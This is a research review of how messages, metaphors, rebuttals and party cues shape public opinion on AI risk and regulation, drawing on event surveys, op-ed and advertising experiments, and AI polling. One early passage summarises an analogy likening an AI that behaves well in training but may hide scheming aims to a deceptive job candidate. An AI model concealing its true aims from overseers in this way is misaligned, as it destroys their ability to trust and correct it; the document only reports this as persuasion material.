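Advocates often measure persuasion by asking people the same question before and after they hear a message. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, which he co-wrote, argues that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the moderator, Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential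 Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People had to choose among seven ranges, so the median moved only from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

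People who attend a talk with that title are not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI researchers asked for a similar estimate in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5 percent. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if people who were unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the average shift is too high. Some may also have raised their estimates because they sensed what the speaker hoped to hear, even though the survey was anonymous.

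Newcomers seemed to change most. Of the 15 people who said they had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. But the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have been more likely to say they had known little. The organisers could have measured the event's effect by inviting more people than the room would hold, choosing the audience by lottery and surveying everyone.

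Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot for a course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. He did not survey participants beforehand. He gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four texts, each about three minutes long. One reported experts' warnings, another explained how AI might pursue its goals too literally, and a third told a story in which people gradually lose control. The fourth was an extended analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell an honest candidate from a flatterer or a schemer, just as people may be unable to tell whether an AI that behaves well in training has good aims.

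Afterwards, 79 percent said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about as many said they had become more supportive of regulation. Of those who read the analogy, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned. These answers are weak evidence of change, because people were judging their own reactions right after reading a text that was plainly meant to worry them. Someone who was already very concerned might say "more concerned" to show that they agreed. Nobody read an unrelated text, so there is no way to know how many people would have given the same answer anyway.

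The differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance (p = .179 for concern and .400 for regulation). Wilson nevertheless reports a "moderate impact" on concern, based on an effect size called Cohen's f. This measures how far apart the groups' averages are, relative to the spread of answers within each group. It can be calculated from F, the test statistic that he used to compare the texts:

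f = √(F × (k − 1) / (N − k)) = √(1.67 × 3 / 96) ≈ 0.23

Here k is the number of texts and N is the number of readers. The result measures how much the texts differed from one another, not whether reading any of them changed people's minds. If the four texts had been equally effective, F would have averaged about 1, giving an f of about 0.18. Wilson's figure for regulation was 0.176.

He paid about $126 for the 80 readers he recruited online, or $1.57 each. At that price, it would cost about $2,500 to have 800 people read the story about the child and another 800 read the same warning without it. A study of that size would have a good chance of detecting a typical effect of metaphor.

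## How long effects last and what opposing messages do to them

Most experiments on metaphors and AI warnings show people one side and question them within minutes, so they don't measure whether effects last or survive opposing messages. Someone alarmed by an article about AI may have forgotten about it by the time a bill comes to a vote, and will probably have heard from the bill's opponents by then. Studies of election adverts, newspaper opinion pieces and news stories have followed people for longer, and some have added opposing messages.

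### A television campaign that faded within a week

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign broadcast about $2 million of television and radio adverts. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomly chose when the adverts would start and how many television adverts would run in 18 of the campaign's 20 media markets (areas served by the same stations). They telephoned about 1,000 voters a day and asked about the candidates without mentioning the adverts.

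According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television adverts ran. One week later the effect was practically zero (−0.17 points). The radio adverts had no significant effect at any time.

The true effect after a week may not be exactly zero, since the study randomised only 18 markets. The Journalist's Resource quotes the researchers describing the later effects more cautiously, as "smaller and statistically equivocal". But most of the gain had clearly disappeared well before the primary election in March.

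Perry's main television advert showed sweeping landscapes and ordinary Texans, and ended by asking viewers whether they were proud of Texas. It mentioned some of the state's achievements but gave viewers few facts or arguments to remember. Perry was also running for governor. Other research on American elections suggests that advertising has larger immediate effects in state and local races than in presidential ones, but that those effects fade faster and more completely.

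### Opinion pieces that still had an effect after a month

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found much slower decay. The researchers randomly assigned about 3,570 people on Mechanical Turk to read one of five real op-eds or nothing. Each op-ed argued for a libertarian position, such as a flat income tax or vouchers that veterans could spend on private health insurance. Participants answered the same questions right after reading, 10 days later and 30 days later, without seeing the op-ed again.

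At first, the op-eds moved readers towards the writer's position by between 0.43 and 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. On broader measures that combined several questions about each topic, the effects ranged from 0.28 to 0.70 standard deviations, well above the average of about 0.1 to 0.2 for metaphors. About half of each effect remained after ten days, and about the same amount remained after 30.

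The op-ed in defence of Wall Street shows how unusual this pattern is. Its initial effect was 0.70 standard deviations, so about 0.35 remained after ten days. If the effect had gone on halving every ten days, the amount left after 30 days would have been

0.70 × (1/2)^(30/10) = 0.70 × 0.125 ≈ 0.09

Instead, it was still around 0.35. Just over 400 people in each of the two groups answered the last survey, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.09 and 0.35.

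Coppock and colleagues had expected the effects to keep shrinking. They suggest that an op-ed both primes readers, bringing certain considerations to the front of their minds, and gives them new information. On this account, about half of the Wall Street effect came from priming, which wore off within ten days, and the other half came from information, which people kept. They present this only as an initial explanation, and the experiment didn't measure what anyone had learned.

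By the last of the three surveys, 31 percent of participants had dropped out. They may differ from those who stayed, though the op-eds didn't seem to affect who left. Participants might also have remembered their first answers and repeated them to seem consistent, so the researchers included a distraction experiment in the second survey.

The choice of op-eds may also have been biased. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose scholars wrote most of the op-eds, and Cato paid the participants. But the researchers registered most of their analyses in advance, and Cato had agreed to let them publish whatever they found.

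The researchers repeated the experiment with about 2,200 people who work in or around politics and policy, including congressional staff, journalists, law professors and bankers. The initial effects were smaller, between 0.10 and 0.57 standard deviations, and again about half remained after ten days. They had predicted smaller effects because such people have heard more arguments and hold steadier opinions.

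Decay also raises the cost of each lasting change of opinion. Coppock and colleagues estimate that a typical op-ed reaches 400,000 readers, and that an advertisement of the same size in the *New York Times* costs about $50,000. If 20 percent of readers change their minds, as their larger estimate implies, that is 80,000 people at about 63 cents each. If only half of them still hold the new opinion a month later, the cost doubles to $1.25 each. Coppock and colleagues think their estimates of the op-eds' effects may be an upper bound, because readers of a real newspaper can skip an op-ed they expect to disagree with. J-PAL puts the cost of the Perry adverts at under $5 per voter, but little of their effect remained a week later.

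### News stories

The choice of emphasis in a news story can also have a lasting effect, even though news stories usually argue less openly than op-eds. In *Getting real* (2011), Lecheler and de Vreese ran a framing experiment with 625 people and measured opinions again after one day, one week and two weeks. They found the effects surprisingly persistent, especially among people with a moderate knowledge of politics, for whom they lasted longest. This may be because these people knew enough to understand the story but not enough to have settled views.

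In Pan, Shao and Xu's *How Government-Controlled Media Shifts Policy Attitudes through Framing*, Chinese participants watched state television segments that presented the reform of state-owned companies, or relations with the Philippines, in opposite ways. Their opinions moved towards the segment's position. The effect was still there up to 48 hours later, though only 354 of the 830 participants answered the later survey.

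An article in Communication Currents, a magazine about communication research, describes a longer test in which some people read one news article and others read several with the same frame over two weeks. A single article still had an effect after two weeks but not after six. Among people who read several, the effect was larger at two weeks and still detectable at six weeks, which was four weeks after the last article.

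The table sets these results side by side.

| Study | Message | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Television adverts | +4.73 points | −0.17 points after a week |
| Coppock and colleagues, general public | One op-ed | 0.28 to 0.70 standard deviations | About half after 10 days and after 30 |
| Coppock and colleagues, policy professionals | One op-ed | 0.10 to 0.57 standard deviations | About half after 10 days |
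| Lecheler and de Vreese | A framed news story | Effect | Still present after 2 weeks |
| Pan and colleagues | A television news segment | Effect | Still present after up to 48 hours |
| Communication Currents | One news article | Effect | Present after 2 weeks, gone after 6 |
| Communication Currents | Several articles, same frame | Effect | Still present after 6 weeks |

The medium alone can't explain the differences in duration. The adverts promoted a politician during a real campaign, while participants in the other studies read or watched what researchers gave them and then answered questions about the same subject.

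### Would a metaphor last?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI risk that questioned people again days or weeks after they read a message. The crime experiments with "beast" and "virus" and the tests of Munich, Vietnam and Chernobyl don't seem to have done this either. The political meta-analysis used only first measurements, so it can't show how long effects last. There is therefore no direct evidence on how long hearing AI compared with nuclear weapons affects someone's views.

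In *Fleeting, fading, or far-reaching?* (2012), Baden and Lecheler argue on theoretical grounds that a framing effect lasts only if the message lastingly changes what a person knows. If the message merely makes existing knowledge easier to recall for a while, the effect should disappear quickly.

By that reasoning, calling crime a "beast" instead of a "problem" should have a brief effect, since it tells readers nothing new. The effect of comparing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub is more likely to last, because someone who has understood why the water keeps rising may still understand it a month later. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons could have a brief or a lasting effect. The comparison is probably new to many people, but a reader might remember only that somebody said AI was dangerous.

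A small effect also becomes much harder to detect when it halves. Suppose a metaphor has an initial effect of d = 0.14 on a rating, and half of that effect remains after ten days. The sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who needs 800 people per group to detect the initial effect needs 3,200 per group to detect the remaining 0.07. If a fifth of participants don't come back, the study has to start with 4,000 per group. Cost may be one reason nobody has run such a study.

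### Repetition and settled opinions

Campaigns repeat their messages, so the effect of a single reading may understate the effect of a campaign. *Framing politics* (Lecheler, 2010) explains why repetition might help. Information that a message brings to mind soon becomes harder to recall, while what people learn from the message fades more slowly. Each repetition brings the information back to mind and reteaches whatever people have forgotten.

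She tested this with 1,324 people, some of whom saw the same news frame twice, between 15 minutes and two weeks apart. In the thesis, she concluded that repetition consolidates an effect, and more so when the gap is short. According to the later, more cautious journal version, repetition did not systematically strengthen the effect on opinions, although it could when the second exposure followed soon after the first. Repetition may therefore prolong an effect more than it enlarges it, which would fit the six-week result in Communication Currents.

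How long an effect lasts also depends on what people already think. Someone who has opposed a flat tax for years will probably return to their old reasons as the op-ed fades from memory, whereas someone who had no view has no earlier position to return to. Lecheler notes that, apart from a few fiercely disputed issues, most people have had little exposure to a political question and their attitudes are unstable. This makes their attitudes easier to change, but also makes it easier for the next message to reverse the change.

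The op-eds also moved people with opposing views. Across the five libertarian op-eds, Republicans in the Mechanical Turk sample shifted 0.88 points toward the writers' views on the seven-point scale, and Democrats shifted 0.58. The effects faded in a similar way among Republicans, Democrats and independents.

### Opposing messages at the same time

The experiment included no messages opposing the op-eds. The political scientist John Zaller argued in the 1990s that the media change opinion substantially only when they repeat one consistent message, and that the effects of conflicting messages cancel out.

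Sniderman and Theriault (2004) tested this by adding a group that saw two competing frames together. Earlier framing experiments had mostly shown people only one. According to Lecheler's summary of the results, the frames had less influence on this group, and people's own beliefs had more. For example, someone who generally distrusts government regulation may overlook that distrust if a question about an AI law mentions only the danger. If the question also mentions the cost of regulation, it reminds her of her usual view.

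In Bingaman's experiment on AI, people who read both a sentence about benefits and a sentence about dangers supported AI about as much as the control group did. That result would be expected if the two sentences cancelled out, but it is weak evidence that they did, because neither sentence had a significant effect compared with the control group when it appeared alone.

Opposing frames don't always cancel, because one may be more convincing than the other. Chong and Druckman (2007) therefore tested frames of different strengths and found that competition encourages people to weigh the merits of each interpretation, which makes them more likely to reject a weak one. A frame's effect depended on how good people judged it to be, not on how often they received it. When frames compete, a group that repeats a poor argument against AI regulation five times may gain no advantage over an opponent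 who makes a good argument once.

This result also affects how to interpret experiments that show readers only one message. A weak comparison can seem to work when it goes unchallenged but fail when readers see a better argument beside it. That would fit the small effects Amsalem and Zoizner found when frames compete.

### Opposing messages on different days

People rarely hear both sides of a debate at once. In a later study (2010), Chong and Druckman varied the order of competing messages and questioned people again after three weeks. The most recent message tended to have the most influence. People who receive opposing messages weeks apart may never compare them, so a weak argument can succeed if it arrives after their memory of a stronger one has faded.

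In Lecheler's experiment with 1,324 people, the latest frame also had the strongest effect on opinion. This recency effect was weaker in people who knew more about politics, and repetition was more likely to consolidate a frame's effect on them. Chong and Druckman found similar stability in people who form a judgment while they read and later recall it. Other people form an opinion when asked, from whatever they can remember, which is often the last thing they heard.

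Decay can produce this advantage even if both messages are equally good. Suppose a warning about AI raises support for a law by 0.4 standard deviations, and a rebuttal lowers it by the same amount. Suppose also that both effects fade as the op-eds' did, losing half in ten days and then staying level, and that they simply add up. If people read both on the same day, the result is zero. If the rebuttal comes ten days after the warning, the result on that day is

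0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2

The rebuttal outweighs the earlier message, although it is no more persuasive. Ten days later it has also lost half its effect, and the net effect is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. In this case, speaking last helps only if people vote or answer a poll soon afterwards. If effects vanish within a week, as they did with the Perry adverts, only messages from the last few days before the vote or poll matter.

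### Answering a metaphor

A campaigner can reject an opponent's metaphor or analogy, replace it, or extend it. Suppose a senator says that AI is like nuclear weapons and needs international inspectors. A critic could deny that the comparison fits, since nobody can copy a warhead onto a laptop, or could compare AI to electricity instead. He could also accept the comparison and extend it by saying that the first countries to build nuclear weapons gained decades of influence, so America should build advanced AI first. Mio (1996) studied replies that extend an opponent's metaphor in this way.

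Extending a metaphor is attractive because the audience has already matched AI with nuclear weapons, so the critic only has to change the conclusion they draw. Spellman and Holyoak's study showed plenty of room for this. Students who all accepted the comparison of Saddam Hussein to Hitler still disagreed about which Second World War country America corresponded to.

In Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare's experiment on ten issues, the metaphor's small advantage disappeared when the researchers gave each remedy the other metaphor's wording. An opponent who borrows a metaphor's wording might cancel its advantage without winning people over. But this evidence is rough, because the change was not statistically significant and the participants weren't reading a debate.

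It is probably easier to deny that AI is like nuclear weapons than that crime is like a virus, and some people in the Rethink Priorities survey did so without prompting. Their comments show how people object to an analogy, but not whether such objections change anyone else's mind. A critic who denies a comparison also has to repeat it, which may remind people of it.

To find out which reply works best, researchers would have to show everyone the senator's analogy and then randomly assign each person one of the critic's three replies. A fourth group should hear no reply, since the analogy's effect might fade by itself.

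### Arguments about AI risk, with and without rebuttals

The closest thing to a test of opposing messages about AI risk is an informal, four-round survey of about 570 Americans by two contributors to the AI Impacts wiki. They had collected arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity and wanted to know whether the public agreed with them about which ones were weak.

Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven texts, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5 and estimated the probability again. Ten of the texts were arguments for AI risk, and the eleventh was a control containing only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

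In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed below it. The organisers were surprised that people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate of the risk. With the counterarguments shown, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1 percent of the time.

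The organisers removed the counterarguments from the second and fourth rounds, and estimates then rose on average. In the main round, with about 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. Readers of the ten real arguments raised theirs by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Even this small rise is uncertain, because if the percentages describe all 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

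The organisers think the counterarguments caused the reversal. They may be right, but they compared different rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments or not, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. The comparison with counterarguments also included only 40 people. If the arguments and counterarguments had cancelled out, roughly equal numbers of people should have moved each way, so the counterarguments seem to have had the stronger effect, perhaps partly because participants read them last.

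Answers also differed greatly depending on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent.

- People who used the slider changed their estimates much more often, in both directions. The organisers point out that it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so many of these changes probably weren't changes of mind.
- People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. Two of the buttons were for "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent", which may have made low answers seem more normal.
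- People who used buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number, although they had to move to a different range for a change to register.

To calculate averages, the organisers treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its lowest and highest values. The range from 5 to 25 percent counts as √(5 × 25) ≈ 11 percent, and the range from 1 to 5 percent as about 2 percent. Someone who moves from the lower range to the higher one therefore raises their estimate by about 9 points, seven times the average change in the whole round. A few people choosing a neighbouring range could account for much of that average change.

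Ratings of how compelling the texts were are a poor guide to how much they raised estimates of risk. The text about music production was among the three most compelling but also among the three that raised estimates least. People may have been judging whether it was a good argument that AI will make music. Another participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. These mismatches are another reason to distrust message tests that ask people which text they find most convincing.

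Arguments about people losing control of ordinary human processes, or misusing powerful tools, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI as a new and more capable kind of agent, including one that describes it as a second species, raised them somewhat less. With about 45 people per text, the ranking could easily change in a new sample. The organisers called it a "small and scrappy poll" and said they had not carefully analysed the results or checked them for errors.

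The argument from expert opinion ranked last, although advocates often use it. One reader of the results suggested that this was because the text implied that experts put the risk at around 5 percent, while participants' average estimate was 24 percent and their median was 11. Participants who started above 5 percent and trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimates. A statement from Geoffrey Hinton or another scientist who gives a much higher figure might have raised them.

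## Party cues against message content

Voters who hear an argument for an AI law often also hear which parties or politicians support it. Political scientists call this information a party cue, and it lets people form an opinion on a bill without knowing what is in it. If most people do that, whether a campaigner compares AI to nuclear weapons or to electricity will have little effect on their opinions.

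To measure the effect of a party cue, researchers have to tell some participants, chosen at random, what their party or its leader thinks. Comparing Republicans with Democrats doesn't measure that effect. Republicans seemed to respond less to the crime metaphors in 2013, but nobody had told them where their party stood, so that result is about opinions they already held.

### When the party outweighs the argument

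Cohen (2003) described a welfare policy to American students, generous in one version and strict in another, and told them which party supported it. Their opinions depended almost entirely on their own party's position, and they didn't realise how much it had influenced them. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites similar evidence from Hill and Huber (2019), who found that people move closer to their own party's politicians when they learn how each party voted in Congress. But it also cites Mullinix (2015), who found that people don't follow their party blindly on every issue.

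In survey experiments in Denmark, Slothuus and de Vreese (2010) found that people responded more favourably to a frame when the party they voted for promoted it than when another party did. This bias was stronger on an issue that divided the parties, and among people who knew more about politics. If the same holds for AI, a comparison with nuclear weapons might persuade Democrats more when it comes from a Democrat than from a Republican.

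Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested whether a sharp divide between the parties changes how people respond to arguments. Americans read strong or weak arguments about offshore drilling or about a law to help some young immigrants stay in the country. Some also read which side each party tended to take, and that the parties were either sharply divided or only mildly divided, with members of both parties on each side. People who read nothing about the parties, or read that the division was mild, moved towards the stronger argument. Those who read that the division was sharp followed their party even if the other side had the better argument, and became more confident in their opinions.

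### When the argument still counts

Bullock (2011) reached a more hopeful conclusion. He gave people articles about changes to a public health care programme, varying the policy's content separately from the party cue. The content affected opinions at least as much as the cue did, and cues didn't seem to stop people from thinking about the policy. Bullock warned that people rarely know even a little about a policy, so his results may describe an unusually well-informed public.

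Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) ran the broadest test, in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some participants that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, held the opposite position. The leaders' positions changed opinions, often more than the messages did. But the messages worked about as well when the leader disagreed with them as when participants read nothing about the leader.

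A party cue can have a larger effect than a message without reducing the message's effect. Suppose half of Republicans support an AI law, a good argument raises support by 6 points, and learning that Trump opposes the law lowers it by 10. If the two effects simply add, support would be 46% among Republicans who get both the argument and the cue, compared with 40% among those who get only the cue.

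| | No argument | Argument for the law |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 50% | 56% |
| Trump opposes the law | 40% | 46% |

The argument adds 6 points in both rows, which is the pattern Tappin and colleagues found. Comparing only the first and last cells, where support falls from 50 to 46 percent, could wrongly suggest that the argument had stopped working. In the polarised condition that Druckman and colleagues created, the argument had less effect, so the last cell would be closer to 40 percent.

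The studies also used different cues. Tappin and colleagues told people what one leader thought, while Druckman and colleagues described two parties at odds, which may remind people that the issue is a contest between their side and the other. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that real leaders' positions usually come with justifications and talking points from partisan media, which their cues lacked. A leader who supplies a counterargument may weaken a message more than one who merely disagrees with it.

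The result seems solid. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced it independently in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that it survived several further checks. Because they were checking the original experiment, their work can't show whether the same thing would happen with stronger cues.

The main limitation is that none of these experiments tested a metaphor or an analogy against a party cue. Bullock varied policy details, and Tappin and colleagues used arguments and evidence. A reader who learns something new about a policy has a reason to keep their view of it when a party leader disagrees, but a label such as "beast" gives them no such reason.

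### The leader's words in an actor's voice

In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) separated the effect of a politician's message from the effect of the politician delivering it. Participants listened to speeches for and against immigration, delivered either by Barack Obama or Donald Trump or by an actor reading the same words. The study also included presidential speeches with no ideological content, in case hearing a familiar leader changes people's answers regardless of what he says.

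Hearing the message from the leader increased its effect only when he took an unexpected position and the listeners belonged to his own party. A Republican might therefore take more notice of a speech in favour of immigration when Trump gives it than when an actor reads it, while hearing the same speech from Obama would add nothing to its effect.

If this holds for AI, a call for strict AI rules would be most persuasive coming from a Republican politician who had previously opposed them. The conservatives in Engagious' dial tests who were unmoved by warnings from company heads might have reacted differently to such a politician, or they might have disliked the warning whoever gave it.

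### "Nuclear" or "atomic"

A recent experiment on nuclear power tested party information and message wording together. The researchers asked 901 Democrats and 733 Republicans on Mechanical Turk to estimate what percentage of scientists, their own party or the other party supported expanding nuclear power. Participants then read the real figure in a single sentence and made a second estimate. Some read about "nuclear" energy throughout and others about "atomic" energy, a term the researchers thought might remind people less of war and pollution.

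The choice of word had no detectable effect on attitudes to nuclear power, though neither word is a metaphor. With 709 people in one group and 925 in the other, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.14, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size metaphors usually have. The only significant difference among several outcomes was that people who read "atomic" trusted scientists a little less (5.12 against 5.43), perhaps because the unusual word seemed like an attempt to mislead them.

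The result about parties is harder to interpret. The change in people's estimates was about 7 points lower, on average, among those who read about their own party than among those who read about the other party. The researchers had expected people who read about their own party to raise their estimates, and they suggest that the message may have backfired.

People may have revised their estimates because they believed the figure they read. Someone who guesses that 70 percent of Republicans support nuclear power and then reads that 60 percent do should lower their estimate, and someone who guessed 40 should raise it. The size of the revision depends mostly on how wrong the guess was, which could easily differ between people's own party and the other one. The estimates therefore show whether people learned a number, but are weak evidence of whether their party's support persuaded them.

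The experiment also measured attitudes, and the researchers report that party information worsened them by lowering the estimates. But without a group that read no figure, it's difficult to know whether reading about one's party made anyone more or less favourable to nuclear power. The design could also have shown whether the word "atomic" matters more when people's own party is on its side, but the researchers published the word's effect only for all participants together.

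### Where the parties stand on AI

Americans in both parties are worried about AI, and until recently Republicans were more worried than Democrats. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), in 2021 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The parties were almost level in 2025, and by June 2026 the share was higher among Democrats, at 56 percent compared with 49 percent of Republicans.

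Most of the recent change came from the more ideological members of each party. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates. This pattern is consistent with people who follow politics closely picking up their party's position first, as the Danish experiments might suggest. But polls can't show that party cues caused the change, since liberals and conservatives may have reacted differently to the same news about AI.

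Concern is still widespread on both sides. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random, which is a better method than letting anyone sign up. All five found more negative than positive views of AI.

Questions about what the government should do divide the parties more. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that asked whether the government had done too little about AI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia in October whether the government should do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves. The University of Maryland showed people arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, then asked them about the treaty.

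| Opinion | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 56% | 49% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Pew Research Center | 75% | 68% |
| Government has done too little about AI | Annenberg, in ScienceBlog | 77% | 53% |
| Government should do more to regulate AI | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (Georgia) | 82% | 61% |
| The US should work for a treaty banning autonomous weapons | University of Maryland | 77% | 75% |

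The gaps of 21 and 24 points on regulation are large, but most Republicans still gave the same answer as most Democrats. The wording may also exaggerate the disagreement, because saying that the government has done too little about AI is partly a criticism of the sitting Republican president. The gap was only 2 points on the treaty question, which doesn't ask people to judge anyone's record.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a February survey in which Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Democrats may want strict rules but not trust this administration to write them.

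The partisan gap may have grown, but the evidence for that is poor. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 poll in which 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Party made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. The larger gaps found in 2026 come from different questions and samples, so they don't establish a trend.

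The parties differ more clearly on how fast AI should develop. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Competition with China may be one reason. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 percent of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. People can therefore accept a warning about AI and still oppose slowing down because of China.

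Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that slightly more voters trusted Republicans to handle AI in a *New York Times*/Siena poll, while few people in the Associated Press-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage. Axios (2026) reports that partisans have moved further apart on OpenAI, whose reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic was still only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A dispute with a party's leader evidently doesn't always turn his supporters against a company, though many of them may never have heard of Anthropic.

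### Left and right in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that left-right ideology barely predicted people's views on AI rules. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Varying the features independently let the researchers calculate how much each one affected people's choices. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first. The other two features had about a quarter as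 much effect.

People on the left and right made similar choices, and ideology didn't predict how strongly they agreed that AI needs regulation. Perceived risk from AI predicted both their choices and their agreement. If perceived risk causes support for regulation, a comparison that makes AI seem more dangerous might increase that support. But the researchers didn't assign people's beliefs about risk, and a cautious person may both see more danger and prefer stricter rules.

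The finding about ideology is limited evidence about American parties, because it combines all seven countries and only 2,012 of the participants were American. If the left and right differed by 14 points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the combined difference would be about 2 points. Ideology also differs from party loyalty. A conservative with no firm view on AI may still adopt one when Trump announces his. The study didn't test this, because none of the invented proposals carried a politician's name.

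### Experiments on who speaks about AI

A brief search in late 2026 found no experiment that randomly attached a party, or a leader such as Trump, to a position on AI regulation, and none that crossed an AI analogy with a party cue. The search may have missed unpublished or obscure studies.

The study closest to a test of party cues varied the messenger's profession instead of party. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. Scientists and journalists may influence people for other reasons, but they don't show people where their party stands.

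In the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Since the three men said different things, voters may have been responding to the message or to the speaker.

Two other studies are less directly relevant. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, analysed how prominent figures talk to the public about AI, but their experiment was about media coverage. The registered experiment *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* was due to run from August to November 2026. Its participants think about one side of their identity, such as their economic position, before they judge AI policies. This could show whether identity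 affects their opinions, but they don't learn which party supports which policy.

Outside AI, the nearest thing is Blair and colleagues' imprecise test of whether the party of a president who cites history matters.

Crossing an AI analogy with a party cue would take four groups. Suppose all the participants are Republicans and the text argues for an AI treaty. One group reads the argument in plain words, the second reads it with a nuclear analogy, and the other two read the same texts after learning that Trump opposes the treaty. The researchers then compare the analogy's effect with and without the cue. Because they are comparing two differences, each with its own margin of error, they need twice as many people per group as they would for one:

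n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 31.36 / 0.11² ≈ 2,600

Here d is the amount by which the cue changes the analogy's effect. With about 10,400 people in total, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it if Trump's opposition eliminated an effect of 0.11, the average for metaphors in political experiments. If his opposition only halved the effect, researchers would need four times as many people, more than 41,000, for the same chance of detecting the change. Tappin and colleagues studied longer messages with arguments and evidence, which give a cue a larger effect to weaken.

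### If the parties take sides

New issues often start without clear party lines. *How new issues become polarized* found broad support for AI policy among legislators of both parties in the early years, and attributed it partly to the absence of established party cues. Without such cues, voters rely more on a speaker's arguments. The experiment by Druckman and colleagues suggests that the better argument then has more influence, so a campaigner can probably persuade people more easily now than after the parties have divided.

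A metaphor won't necessarily change people's views just because party cues interfere less, since a party cue can only interfere with a message that would otherwise persuade people.

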